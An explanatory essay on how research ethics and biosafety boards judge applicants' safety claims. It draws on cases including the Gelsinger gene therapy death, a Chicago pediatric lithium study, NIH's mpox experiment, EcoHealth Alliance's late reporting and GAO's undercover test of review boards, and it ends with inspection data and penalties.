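Suppose a doctor wants to test a new pill for severe eczema on 200 adults and expects 60 of them to get lasting relief. The main danger is serious liver damage. The board decides to accept at most one expected case of liver damage for every 100 patients who get relief, which comes to 0.6 cases for this trial. The doctor puts the chance of liver damage at 1 in 1,000 per patient, but her unpublished animal studies suggest it is closer to 1 in 50.

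| | Doctor's figure | Figure from the animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of liver damage per patient | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected cases among 200 patients | 0.2 | 4 |
| Most the board would accept | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one case | 18 percent | 98 percent |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The pill, the patients and the benefit are the same in both columns. The decision changes at a risk of 3 in 1,000, because 200 × 0.003 = 0.6. A doctor who believed the risk was 4 in 1,000 could therefore get approval by writing 2 in 1,000, and nobody could detect so small a change by reading the application.

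Few boards would specify exactly how to weigh liver damage against eczema, and their members would disagree if they tried. But a rough calculation shows which number matters most and how accurate it needs to be.

It also shows how little a short safety record proves. Suppose the doctor has already given the pill to 20 people, none of whom had liver damage. If the true risk were 1 in 50, a group of 20 would still have no cases about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, her record rules out only risks above about 14 percent. She would need about 1,000 patients without a single case to rule out a risk above 3 in 1,000. A board that required such a record could never approve the first trial of anything, so boards have to limit the damage in other ways, such as having her treat a few patients at a time.

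### Why an estimate may be too low

The doctor could have arrived at 1 in 1,000 in several ways. She may have concealed a case of liver damage among her first 20 patients. If she sincerely believes that the animal results do not apply to people, she may only be too optimistic. She may also have no good evidence either way. An honest application would then report no cases in 20 patients and a risk that could be as high as 14 percent, and confidently stating 1 in 1,000 instead would be a misstatement.

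Even a fair estimate of risk can go out of date. Suppose the ninth patient in the new trial has an abnormal liver test and the doctor attributes it to alcohol. The doctor may be right, but if she does not report the result, the board will keep relying on an estimate that she has reason to doubt.

An application that understates a risk looks the same whether the doctor hid bad results or was too optimistic about them, but the remedies differ. Someone who inspects the patients' records can find a hidden case. Inspection helps less against optimism, because an optimistic doctor will willingly share the records and explain why the bad results do not count.

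### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died on September 17, 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected a modified virus into his liver. In *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009), the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson describes him as the first person reported to die in a gene therapy trial.

Gelsinger had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited shortage of a liver enzyme the body needs to clear ammonia. High ammonia levels can cause coma and death. The researchers hoped the virus would carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. But this was a Phase I trial, which tests safety, and Gelsinger had a mild form of the disease that medication controlled. He had little to gain, and most of the benefit would go to later patients. A board can accept that arrangement only if the risk is low, so the case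 for the trial depended heavily on its safety data.

According to CHISE's *Jesse Gelsinger*, FDA investigators found three main faults:

- The researchers enrolled Gelsinger as a substitute for a volunteer who had dropped out, although his ammonia level should have excluded him.
- The university did not report that two earlier patients had suffered serious side effects.
- The consent documents did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment.

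The FDA suspended all human experiments at the university's gene therapy institute (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled about six weeks later for an undisclosed sum.

The Justice Department went further than the FDA. In a press release reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), it alleged that the treatment had been toxic enough in earlier participants that the researchers should have ended the study. It also alleged that they misrepresented the clinical findings in reports to the FDA, NIH and the IRBs between July 1998 and September 1999. If the allegations are true, the boards approved a trial with a limit on acceptable harm, and nobody told them when the trial exceeded it.

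The University of Pennsylvania paid $517,496 to settle the government's claims, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, the other institution involved, paid $514,622. James Wilson, who directed the gene therapy institute and was the trial's sponsor, accepted restrictions on his clinical research for five years, and two other investigators accepted restrictions for three. None of them admitted the allegations, and all maintained that their conduct had been lawful and appropriate. The university had published a rebuttal of the FDA's findings.

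The public evidence does not show whether the researchers concealed the danger or were too optimistic about it. They may have thought the monkey deaths revealed little about the treatment they were giving people. It is harder to find an innocent reason for omitting serious side effects in patients who received the treatment itself. No court ruled on either question, and Robin Fretwell Wilson notes that there is no public court record of the family's lawsuit.

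A doctor from outside the team, even one with no knowledge of gene therapy, could have compared Gelsinger's ammonia test result with the protocol's limit before the injection. The settlement later required a special monitor for any of James Wilson's animal research that could affect the safety of people in a larger clinical project, partly to ensure that the safety results reached the IRB. Such a monitor is sensible for any trial in which the same scientist runs the animal studies and hopes to treat patients.

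### The lithium study in Chicago

Mani Pavuluri, a prominent child psychiatrist at the University of Illinois Chicago, received $3.1 million from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH, for a brain imaging study. She scanned adolescents with bipolar disorder before and after they took lithium and compared their brains with those of healthy children. Lithium is an established treatment for bipolar disorder, but it can harm the kidneys and thyroid and becomes toxic at doses not far above the effective dose. The review board's limits on who could take part were therefore among the study's main safety measures.

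The board approved the study for ages 13 to 16. According to Mad in America's *The $3 Billion Research Breakdown*, a summary of the federal findings (the title should say $3 million), Pavuluri enrolled children younger than 10 and children whose earlier psychiatric medication should have excluded them. She also managed the medical care of some participants after being told to keep her roles as doctor and researcher separate. Some girls did not receive the pregnancy tests described in the consent forms, although lithium can increase the risk of birth defects. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported from official records that she also failed to warn parents properly of the risks and falsified data to cover up the misconduct.

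Offord reports in *Fresh Concerns Raised About UIC Researcher’s Pediatric Drug Study* that the researcher's own sons were among the healthy children in the study. They did not have to take lithium for their part in the comparison, but a child would find it hard to refuse to take part when the researcher is his mother.

The problems emerged after a participant became more irritable and aggressive and entered a ten-day inpatient program. Pavuluri reported this to the IRB in January 2013, according to Retraction Watch's *Hospitalization of participant in child psych study prompted misconduct inquiry* (2016). The university then halted three of her studies, opened a misconduct inquiry and wrote to about 350 participants. The university told families in a 2014 letter, which Retraction Watch obtained, that the researchers had enrolled ineligible patients, left out risks and skipped tests meant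 to make lithium safer.

The board shares responsibility with Pavuluri, who withheld information from it. The university admitted to federal officials that its IRB had improperly fast-tracked the trial and missed serious omissions in the parents' consent forms, according to documents obtained by ProPublica. The IRB had also allowed 89 ineligible children to enroll, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *U of Illinois at Chicago overlooked serious issues with clinical trial*. NIMH concluded that Pavuluri had "increased risk to the study subjects" and also faulted the board. It demanded the full $3.1 million grant back, which the university repaid in December 2017. A spokesperson said the university had not disciplined any employees over the IRB's failures.

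A member of the board's staff who knew nothing about brain scans could have asked for each participant's date of birth and enrollment date and found the first child under 13 within minutes. Finding the missing pregnancy tests would have taken a little longer. Instead, the board learned of the problems when a child went into hospital, and only because the researcher reported it.

### The mpox experiment

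In the two clinical cases, regulators could inspect patients' records. Pathogen research can leave outsiders arguing over whether an experiment ever took place.

In 2022 Bernard Moss, a virologist at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, told *Science* about a possible experiment combining a deadlier strain of the mpox virus with one that spread more easily. Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee later estimated that the resulting virus could have killed 10 to 15 percent of the people it infected, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. The experiment fell outside the government's definition of gain-of-function research at the time because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

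House Energy and Commerce Committee staff began asking about the experiment in October 2022. For almost a year and a half, HHS and NIH told them that nobody had formally proposed or planned it. The committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) cites such denials in a letter from HHS in April 2023, a letter from Moss that June, and written statements by Moss and two other officials for a meeting in September. But NIH's own biosafety committee had approved the project on June 30, 2015, according to its minutes. Axios (2024) reported that HHS eventually acknowledged the approval. In June 2024 the Republican staff published a report accusing the health agencies of obstructing and misleading the House committee.

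HHS answered that nobody had done the experiment and that the committee knew this, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. The committee's staff replied that the department had produced no documents to prove it. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, in *Fauci’s institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*, also pointed to the lack of emails or laboratory notebooks. In July 2024 the committee's leaders threatened a subpoena if HHS did not hand over more records by August 8.

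The House committee was right about the approval. The 2015 minutes contradict the claim that nobody had formally proposed the experiment, whether the officials lied or just failed to check. HHS could still be right that the experiment never happened, because laboratories often get permission for work they later drop. It is hard to prove that an experiment never happened, but the laboratory's notebooks and its inventory of virus samples would be good evidence.

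The biosafety committee had at least seen a proposal. The misstatement to Congress presented the experiment as hypothetical, which made the risk look like zero. Congress was trying to judge how well NIH oversees its own scientists. Congressional staff could have checked in 2022 whether the experiment had been approved by reading the committee's minutes, but institutions did not have to post minutes online until June 2025. Under the three-year limit in NIH's draft biosafety policy, a scientist who still wanted to do the work in 2022 would have had to apply again.

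### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how animal viruses reach people. In 2014 NIAID gave it a five-year grant to study coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The dispute over EcoHealth's reporting does not depend on the origin of COVID-19, which remains unresolved. The fullest official account of the dispute is HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which explains why the department was barring EcoHealth from federal funding.

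#### A limit on virus growth

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous. In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its work fell under the pause. EcoHealth answered that its modified viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop and inform NIAID if the viruses grew much better than expected. NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply. Emails obtained by U.S. Right to Know and described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* indicate that the reviewers relied largely on EcoHealth's assurances and the Wuhan institute's reputation.

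But NIAID also made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. This was a reasonable response to uncertainty because nobody had to predict the result correctly.

NIAID then mistakenly left the condition out of the 2017 award notice. When NIAID restored it in 2018, the comparison was with wild strains, and EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately but was no longer expressly told to stop. HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout.

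#### The late report

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due by September 30, 2019, and arrived on August 3, 2021. NIH staff thought that one experiment in it might have exceeded the limit on growth, and HHS found no sign that EcoHealth had notified NIAID when the result came in. EcoHealth and NIH disagreed about both the experiment and the delay:

| Question | EcoHealth's account | The government's answer |
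|---|---|---|
| Did EcoHealth disclose the result in time? | It was the same experiment that EcoHealth had reported in April 2018 | NIH experts thought that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments |
| Where are the laboratory notebooks? | The Wuhan institute had them, and EcoHealth forwarded NIH's requests | EcoHealth had to give NIH access to its partner's records and made no serious effort to get them |
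| Why was the report late? | EcoHealth tried to file it in July 2019, but NIH's online system locked it out | System logs showed no lockout, and EcoHealth used the system on 72 days over the next two years |

EcoHealth's explanation for the delay is the weakest part of its account. Its president, Peter Daszak, wrote in an October 2021 email that EcoHealth had prepared the report but assumed, after NIH renewed the grant, that it did not need to file it. He did start the report in July 2019, according to the logs, so EcoHealth may have meant to submit it on time.

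Nobody outside Wuhan can settle whether the two experiments were the same without the notebooks, which NIH never received. Daszak said his collaborator at the Wuhan institute had assured him by phone that they were the same. NIH reasonably refused to accept a phone call in place of the original records. EcoHealth's contract with the institute lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records, and NIH apparently did not notice this until it examined the contract during the dispute.

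Daszak's account would not fully clear EcoHealth even if it were true, because the condition called for prompt notice, which a figure in an annual report does not provide. But his account would also mean that NIH had held the result since April 2018 without acting on it. Democratic staff on the House subcommittee that investigated the pandemic thought the results in both reports arguably exceeded the limit. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively.

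#### The debarment

HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. In January 2025 it debarred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, making it ineligible for federal grants and contracts until May 2029. Such bans normally last no more than three years. HHS also debarred Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The Wuhan institute, which did not contest its case, received a ten-year ban in 2023.

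By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak. It also offered to appoint an independent monitor, rewrite its contracts with partners and give up research on genetically modified viruses. The HHS official who decided the case found that these changes came too late to be convincing. Republicans and Democrats on the House subcommittee disagreed about much else, but both criticized EcoHealth's conduct. In a May 2024 report, the Democratic staff rejected the claim that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic but called its professional conduct questionable.

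In a related case, David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in August 2026. Reuters' *Former Fauci adviser pleads guilty to hiding COVID-19 records* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Morens had promised to help restore the bat coronavirus grant after NIH canceled it in 2020, and used a personal email account to keep messages away from public records requests. A lawyer uninvolved in the case told NPR, in *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026), that the charges appeared solid. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists would not discuss Morens but called the criminal prosecution of scientists an authoritarian tactic.

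### What a reviewer can demand

A board should ask for the evidence behind each safety claim in a form that someone else can check. A claim of "no serious side effects" should come with the number of people treated, how long the researchers followed them and where the records are. Without such evidence, a board may accept an invented safety claim, as one did in GAO's undercover test when it believed that regulators had already cleared a fictitious device. Before the work begins, the board should see the contract clause that gives it access to any records a partner institution will hold. A committee can also refuse to keep reviewing vague applications. In March 2026 the biosafety committee at Main Line Health (2026), a Pennsylvania hospital system, decided not to review one investigator's protocols again until the investigator had made every requested revision and supplied enough detail. It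 also considered bringing in outside virologists.

An outside expert's estimate of the risk is the best protection against an applicant's optimism. The expert should see the data but not the applicant's estimate, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. In the eczema trial, the board could accept a disagreement between 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, because its decision would be the same at either risk. If the expert's figure were 1 in 100, the board should refuse the trial or ask for a much smaller one. In a narrow field, the only qualified expert may be the applicant's friend or rival, so the board should also ask the expert for written reasons.

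Applicants should list every bad result, including those in animals and those they blame on something else. The board can then decide whether the monkey results matter. An applicant with nothing to report should have to write "none" and sign it, since a blank space is easier to excuse later. Once the study starts, the hospital laboratory or an independent monitor should send serious results directly to the board. The doctor in the eczema trial could still blame her ninth patient's test result on heavy drinking, but the board would already have the result.

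When nobody can estimate a risk well, a stopping rule is more useful than a better guess. If the doctor treats one patient at a time, waits long enough to see any liver damage and stops at the first case, the trial can cause at most one case, even if the true risk is 1 in 50. Without that rule, she could expect four. Treating patients one at a time would make the trial very slow, so a board might allow groups of five and accept a small chance of more than one case.

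The threshold has to be a number, with a fixed comparison and a reporting deadline. The 2026 pathogen policy relies on the investigator to notice a problem. It is safer for someone outside the team to receive the measurements as they come in. Only the board should be able to let the work resume.

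## How well boards detect false applications

Boards differ in how much evidence they demand, and GAO ran the most direct test of whether this matters. At the request of a House subcommittee, its investigators sent an invented study to three real review boards between January 2008 and March 2009, and one board approved it.

### The undercover test

The investigators first created a medical device company with made-up officials and a mailbox for an address. They also set up the fake review board, which advertised for business by promising "Fast Approval!". One company sent the board a study, and five others asked about its services. Kutz later told Congress that the investigators had told the company that sent the study that they could not help, and had destroyed its documents.

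Next, the fictitious company applied to HHS for the assurance that federal funding requires. It listed the mailbox as its trial site and the fake board as its reviewer. HHS approved the application and issued a number, which the investigators put on the company's website. Staff at one of the real boards later said the number had made the company look credible.

HHS officials said that three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten per person every working day. The employees checked whether the forms were complete but not whether they were true. The officials said more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone who lied would probably be caught when applying for funding. But a company may want the number only to impress a review board, as this one did. According to GAO, HHS later added a notice to its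 website saying that neither a registration nor an assurance means it has evaluated a board's competence.

The study concerned a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which normally need FDA's permission before anyone tests them on people. The investigators had no medical expertise. They assembled a deliberately vague protocol from material on the internet, forged a medical license and wrote a résumé for a fictitious researcher. Then they approached three independent boards.

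| | Coast IRB | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A consent form that a fifth-grader could read, and proof of the researcher's license | Results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of when and where testing would happen |
| What its members or staff thought | "probably very safe" | "awful" and "junk" | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
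| Result | Unanimous approval | Comments that the investigators could not answer | Unanimous vote to reject, according to a member |
| Did it question the forged license? | No | No | No |

Coast erred by believing one false sentence in the application, which stated that FDA had already cleared the device because it was equivalent to one on the market. Coast's minutes show that the board took this as proof that it didn't need to assess the risk any further. A search of FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance. The false sentence stopped further review of the risk, as a false "no" on a pathogen attestation would.

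The other two boards asked for material the investigators did not have, including results from animal tests that had never been done. To comply, the investigators would have had to invent measurements that a specialist would believe. They decided they could not do this and withdrew. Asking for underlying data makes lying harder even if nobody checks the data, but it is a much smaller obstacle to a real scientist. He Jiankui, who used forged ethics documents, could probably have produced convincing animal results.

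Two of the three boards rightly objected to the study because it looked dangerous, but there is no sign that either realized it was fake. None of the three caught the forged license. Its number had the right format, and no board asked the state whether the license was real. If the investigators had invented a safer device, the same license might have satisfied all three boards.

Kutz thought a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed the investigators, who dealt with the boards only by email and fax. Coast disputes this, saying there were also misleading phone calls.

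### Coast's complaint and closure

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified to the subcommittee on March 26, 2009. In a press release carried by Applied Clinical Trials, the company accused GAO of mail and wire fraud and of breaking Virginia law by forging a state medical license. It said that no real trial sponsor had ever defrauded it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. Dueber would have preferred Congress to call a conference of industry leaders.

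Some of this is fair, since Coast did ask for proof of the license and the company's assurance number had come from HHS, so the government had helped vouch for the applicant that fooled Coast. The claim about never having been defrauded is much weaker. Coast discovered this fraud about four months after approving the study, and only because the subcommittee had asked it for documents. A board that does not verify what applicants tell it cannot know how often they lie. Dueber did tell the subcommittee that Coast had changed its procedures to do more checking.

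FDA then sent Coast a warning letter citing five violations, which are listed in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009). Coast had not established that the risks were as low as possible or that they were reasonable for the expected benefit. It had not determined whether the device posed a significant risk. The consent form lacked basic elements, although its wording was the only thing Coast had asked the company to improve. FDA also found that the board had not shown it could judge whether research met the law and professional standards.

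In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrollment in ongoing ones. Several large customers left, and the company closed. About 300 ongoing studies and 3,000 investigators stood to be affected, though presumably nearly all of the investigators had done nothing wrong.

### What three boards can show

One approval from three boards is very little evidence about the other 2,300 or so American boards. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would have approved the study runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. Even the forged license, which got past all three boards, doesn't prove that most boards would miss it. If 70 percent of boards would have questioned it, three boards picked at random would all miss it about 3 percent of the time.

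The investigators chose the three boards by searching online for independent boards with less burdensome initial paperwork, not by random sampling. Such boards may be laxer than average, so the test could exaggerate the problem. But a dishonest applicant would search the same way and needs only one approval. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving the study, and the boards decided independently, an applicant who tried three would get at least one approval about 70 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70).

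A larger test would give a more precise estimate. If 33 of 100 randomly chosen boards approved a fake study, the interval would shrink to roughly 24 to 43 percent. Dueber's objection to the deception would also be easier to meet, since boards could agree in advance to receive an occasional fake without knowing when, much as research participants can agree in advance to be misled. Nobody appears to have run a test on that scale.

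### Whether boards agree with one another

Researchers have more often studied whether different boards reach the same decision about the same honestly described study. Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested this in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001) with 50 American committees that approve experiments on animals. Each committee supplied three protocols it had recently reviewed, and a second committee, chosen at random, reviewed each protocol again. The two committees disagreed on 79 percent of the 150 protocols, and their agreement was no better than chance. The second committee did not know who the researchers were and could not question them, which may explain some of the disagreement, but hardly all of it.

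Boards that review research on people also judge the same study differently. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, 2006). One board exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Rita McWilliams and colleagues (2003) described a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that 31 boards reviewed, rating its risk anywhere from minimal to high.

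These were genuine studies, so they don't measure how often boards fail to detect a false application. A 1982 experiment by Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz came closer to measuring this. They sent three deliberately flawed protocols to major universities, and the 22 boards that took part applied standards of ethics, design and consent inconsistently. However, the flaws were visible in the protocols rather than concealed. Boards that disagree about what an application contains are probably also poor at noticing what it omits, but this is an inference that nobody has measured.

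Disagreement between boards matters most when applicants can choose their reviewer. A company turned down by one independent board can try another, and the second may never hear of the first. When GAO's investigators told the second board in their test that not every board had agreed with its verdict, the response was "Oh, boy...". In 2002 FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about any earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006. A board can still ask about earlier reviews on its own form. An applicant who conceals a rejection would then be making a specific false statement that one phone call could disprove.

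Since 2020, a federally funded study at several American institutions has generally needed only one board's approval. This avoids having 31 boards give different answers about one study, but if the one board accepts a false statement, no second board will review it. GAO notes that institutions now have to rely on outside boards whose effectiveness they cannot assess.

### Who inspects the boards

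Two federal offices inspect IRBs. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, covers research that HHS conducts or pays for, and FDA covers trials of the products it regulates. More than half of boards fall under both. The table shows figures from the 2023 GAO report for fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
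| Share that were routine | 92 percent | 33 percent |
| Organizations inspected each year | About 13 percent | Less than 1 percent |
| Size of a typical inspection | One or more inspectors, up to 3 protocols | 8 to 10 inspectors, 30 to 50 studies and a board meeting or two |

OHRP told GAO that it tries to do three or four routine inspections a year. It oversees boards at 1,641 organizations, so visiting each one once would take more than 400 years at that rate. It had about 21 staff, including three or four in its compliance division. OHRP officials said that their inspections were more thorough than FDA's and had recently found no major systemic problems. GAO replied that they might have found none because they did so few inspections.

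About half of OHRP's routine inspections ended with a finding that the board had broken the rules. FDA gave its most serious classification to 4 percent of its inspections, but the two rates are not directly comparable because FDA records lesser faults separately. The FDA rate was higher for private boards (10 percent) and independent boards (7 percent). Both agencies rarely imposed penalties. In 12 years, FDA imposed restrictions, such as a ban on approving new studies, on eight boards, and OHRP imposed none.

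Such an inspection is also poorly suited to catching a false application. In its warning letters, FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Coast's minutes were good enough to show exactly why it approved the fake device, so an inspector who read the minutes on that approval and then searched FDA's database could have caught the error. But Coast oversaw about 300 studies, so a random sample of three would have had about a 1 percent chance of including the fake device's study.

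The agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many protocols each reviews, and the boards report those numbers themselves. GAO found 96 organizations that had entered identical figures for every board they ran, 301 boards in all. One had added up the protocols at its eight boards and reported the total for each board. OHRP does not verify the numbers, so it relies on the boards to report accurately, much as the boards rely on applicants.

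### What has changed since 2023

FDA inspections have partly recovered from the pandemic, when travel restrictions nearly stopped them. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* reports that the agency classified 86 board inspections that year, up from 29 in 2021 but well below the earlier average. FDA classified only two of the 86 as warranting official action. The agency also completed 17 remote assessments, which it does not regard as equivalent to a visit.

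In 2024 the FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it could manage. It also found that independent boards reviewed around half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. This is a sensible use of limited staff, since a mistake at a large independent board can affect far more people than one at a small hospital's board.

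OHRP, by contrast, has shrunk. The advocacy group Public Citizen reported in June 2025 that the office had about ten staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, and that the Trump administration had disbanded HHS's committee of outside advisers on human research. In July, OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had persuaded NIH to pay for audits of research it funds at outside institutions, even where no one had complained. The NIH official who had agreed to this then retired suddenly, and the plan stopped.

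The workload figures in OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* fit this account. The office had ten open compliance cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and two by the end of that year. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 it had three, all prompted by allegations rather than opened routinely. Over the same 12 months, complaints about research on people rose from 25 a quarter to 47. OHRP can resolve a complaint without opening a case, so the drop in open cases does not prove that it ignored complaints.

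A single serious case can take up most of the compliance division's time. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. OHRP found failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research in general, and it halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, the division's director at the time, said the case took up 60 to 70 percent of her staff's time, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. An office with half as many people would have to drop nearly all its other work to handle a similar case.

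GAO made four recommendations in 2023, and HHS accepted all of them. Their status in GAO's latest update, which describes progress up to December 2025, is mixed:

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| OHRP should make the protocol counts in its registry accurate | Partly addressed; OHRP says staff cuts slowed it down |
| OHRP should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards | Open; OHRP expects staff cuts to affect progress |
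| FDA should do the same | Partly addressed; GAO expects to close it once FDA documents its procedures |
| Both should bring experts together to find ways of measuring whether boards protect people, and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented, though HHS adopted no new measure |

The last entry overstates what was done. The agencies held meetings, and HHS's advisory committee suggested developing new tools and funding research into which ones work. The administration disbanded the committee about a year and a half later.

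### Whether review protects anyone

Nobody knows how much harm American review boards prevent. GAO found that neither FDA nor OHRP had ever assessed this, although an HHS inspector general called for performance measures in 1998 and a presidential commission repeated the request in 2011. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty of evidence that boards vary, but almost none about whether they make participants safer.

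A board's effectiveness is hard to measure. If a trial goes well, the credit may belong to the board, a careful doctor or luck. The injuries a board prevents by refusing a dangerous study can't be counted. Reports of harm are a poor guide too, because a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, however good its members are. So boards measure what they can. Nine of the 11 organizations that GAO questioned collected performance data, mostly on matters such as how many studies they reviewed, how fast, and whether their customers were satisfied. Coast advertised its speed, so it would presumably have scored well on such measures.

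Accreditation does not make up for boards' limited ability to detect false applications. About 200 American organizations are accredited. The process includes a visit by peers, but some experts told GAO that it focuses on policies and paperwork. Accreditors don't audit board decisions or talk to research participants. FDA and OHRP officials said there was no evidence that accreditation makes boards better.

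Boards have also missed risks that no applicant had hidden. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American hospitals compared higher and lower oxygen levels in premature babies to see which better prevented a form of blindness. Both levels were within medical guidelines at the time. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent form approved by the lead university's board had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death at the lower level. The office then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. That guidance was still unfinished ten years later, so some uncertainty among volunteer boards about the term is understandable.

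Klote wanted to rely on experiments rather than opinion. Agencies may waive parts of the Common Rule to test alternatives, and she had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a post at OHRP to coordinate these tests. She doubted, for example, that limited IRB review of privacy arrangements achieved anything, but told Defino that she "didn't have any data" and would not change the rule without it. After her dismissal, she did not know what had happened to the agreement.

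A board's approval is weak evidence that an application was true, but review can still prevent harm. The second and third boards in GAO's test stopped a study that could have hurt people, and the prospect of facing a board like theirs may keep many bad proposals from being written.

### Who found the misstatements

The cases in the table below all became public, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. When a board catches a lie before approval, it usually just rejects the study, and the case goes unreported. The table also omits lies that nobody has caught.

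No reviewing board in these cases found the problem on its own. The three problems discovered within about four months came to light because the people responsible published or disclosed what they had done, or because Congress, which had asked for the test, requested the files. When a team kept quiet, discovery usually took a year or more and depended on an injury, a reporter, or an outsider who happened to compare two documents. Times run from the first known misstatement or departure from the plan, unless otherwise noted in the table.

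| Case | What was false, missing or outdated | Who brought it to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's test of Coast IRB | The company, the device, the license and the FDA clearance | Coast, after Congress asked for documents | About 4 months after approval |
| Zurich, Reddit | AI comments passed off as human; moderators also allege an unapproved change of method | The researchers, who told the moderators | About 4 months |
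| Minnesota, Linux | A study of people described as a study of a process | Other computer scientists, after the team publicized its work | About 4 months |
| Seoul and Pittsburgh, stem cells | Cell lines that did not exist | A whistleblower and journalists, then Seoul National University | Less than a year after the 2005 paper |
| Pennsylvania, Jesse Gelsinger | Allegedly, side effects in earlier patients | Federal investigators, after his death | More than a year |
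| NIH, mpox | A denial to Congress that anyone had formally proposed the experiment | House committee staff | Almost a year and a half |
| He Jiankui, gene editing | A forged approval, and a consent form about a vaccine | A journalist | 20 months |
| EcoHealth Alliance | Allegedly, a result above the limit on virus growth | NIH staff, on reading an overdue report | Almost 2 years after the report was due |
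| Chicago, lithium | Ineligible children, and risks left out | A university inquiry, after the researcher reported a hospital admission | Several years into the study |
| Hunan, Golden Rice | Most of the consent form | Greenpeace, then Chinese officials | 4 years |
| Duke, cameras | Outdoor filming and open release of the footage | An outside researcher drew attention to the data, and the university confirmed the breach | 5 years |
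| Marseille, approval 09-022 | An old approval cited for new studies | Outside scientists who compared papers | More than 10 years after the approval |
| Arizona, Havasupai samples | Uses of blood that participants say nobody explained | A member of the tribe, by chance | 13 years after the first samples |

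## What deters misstatement and what encourages it

The consequences of being found out were far worse for some of these researchers than for others. He Jiankui went to prison, while the principal investigator in Zurich received a formal warning and Carlo Tomasi of Duke apologized in the student newspaper. Whether a penalty deters the next applicant depends on how severe it is, how likely she thinks it is, and whether she thinks the board deserves a truthful answer.

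### What a false statement can cost

| Penalty in the United States | What the authorities must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a study | Noncompliance or unexpected serious harm, whatever the intent | The University of Illinois Chicago halted three of Mani Pavuluri's studies |
| Repayment | A breach of the grant's terms | The same university returned $3.1 million |
| Debarment | Serious misconduct or a serious breach of a grant or contract | EcoHealth Alliance lost access to federal money for five years |
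| FDA disqualification | Repeated or deliberate violations, or false reports to FDA or a trial's sponsor | FDA began proceedings against James Wilson, who later accepted restrictions in a settlement |
| False Claims Act | A knowing or reckless falsehood that affects a federal payment | Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 |
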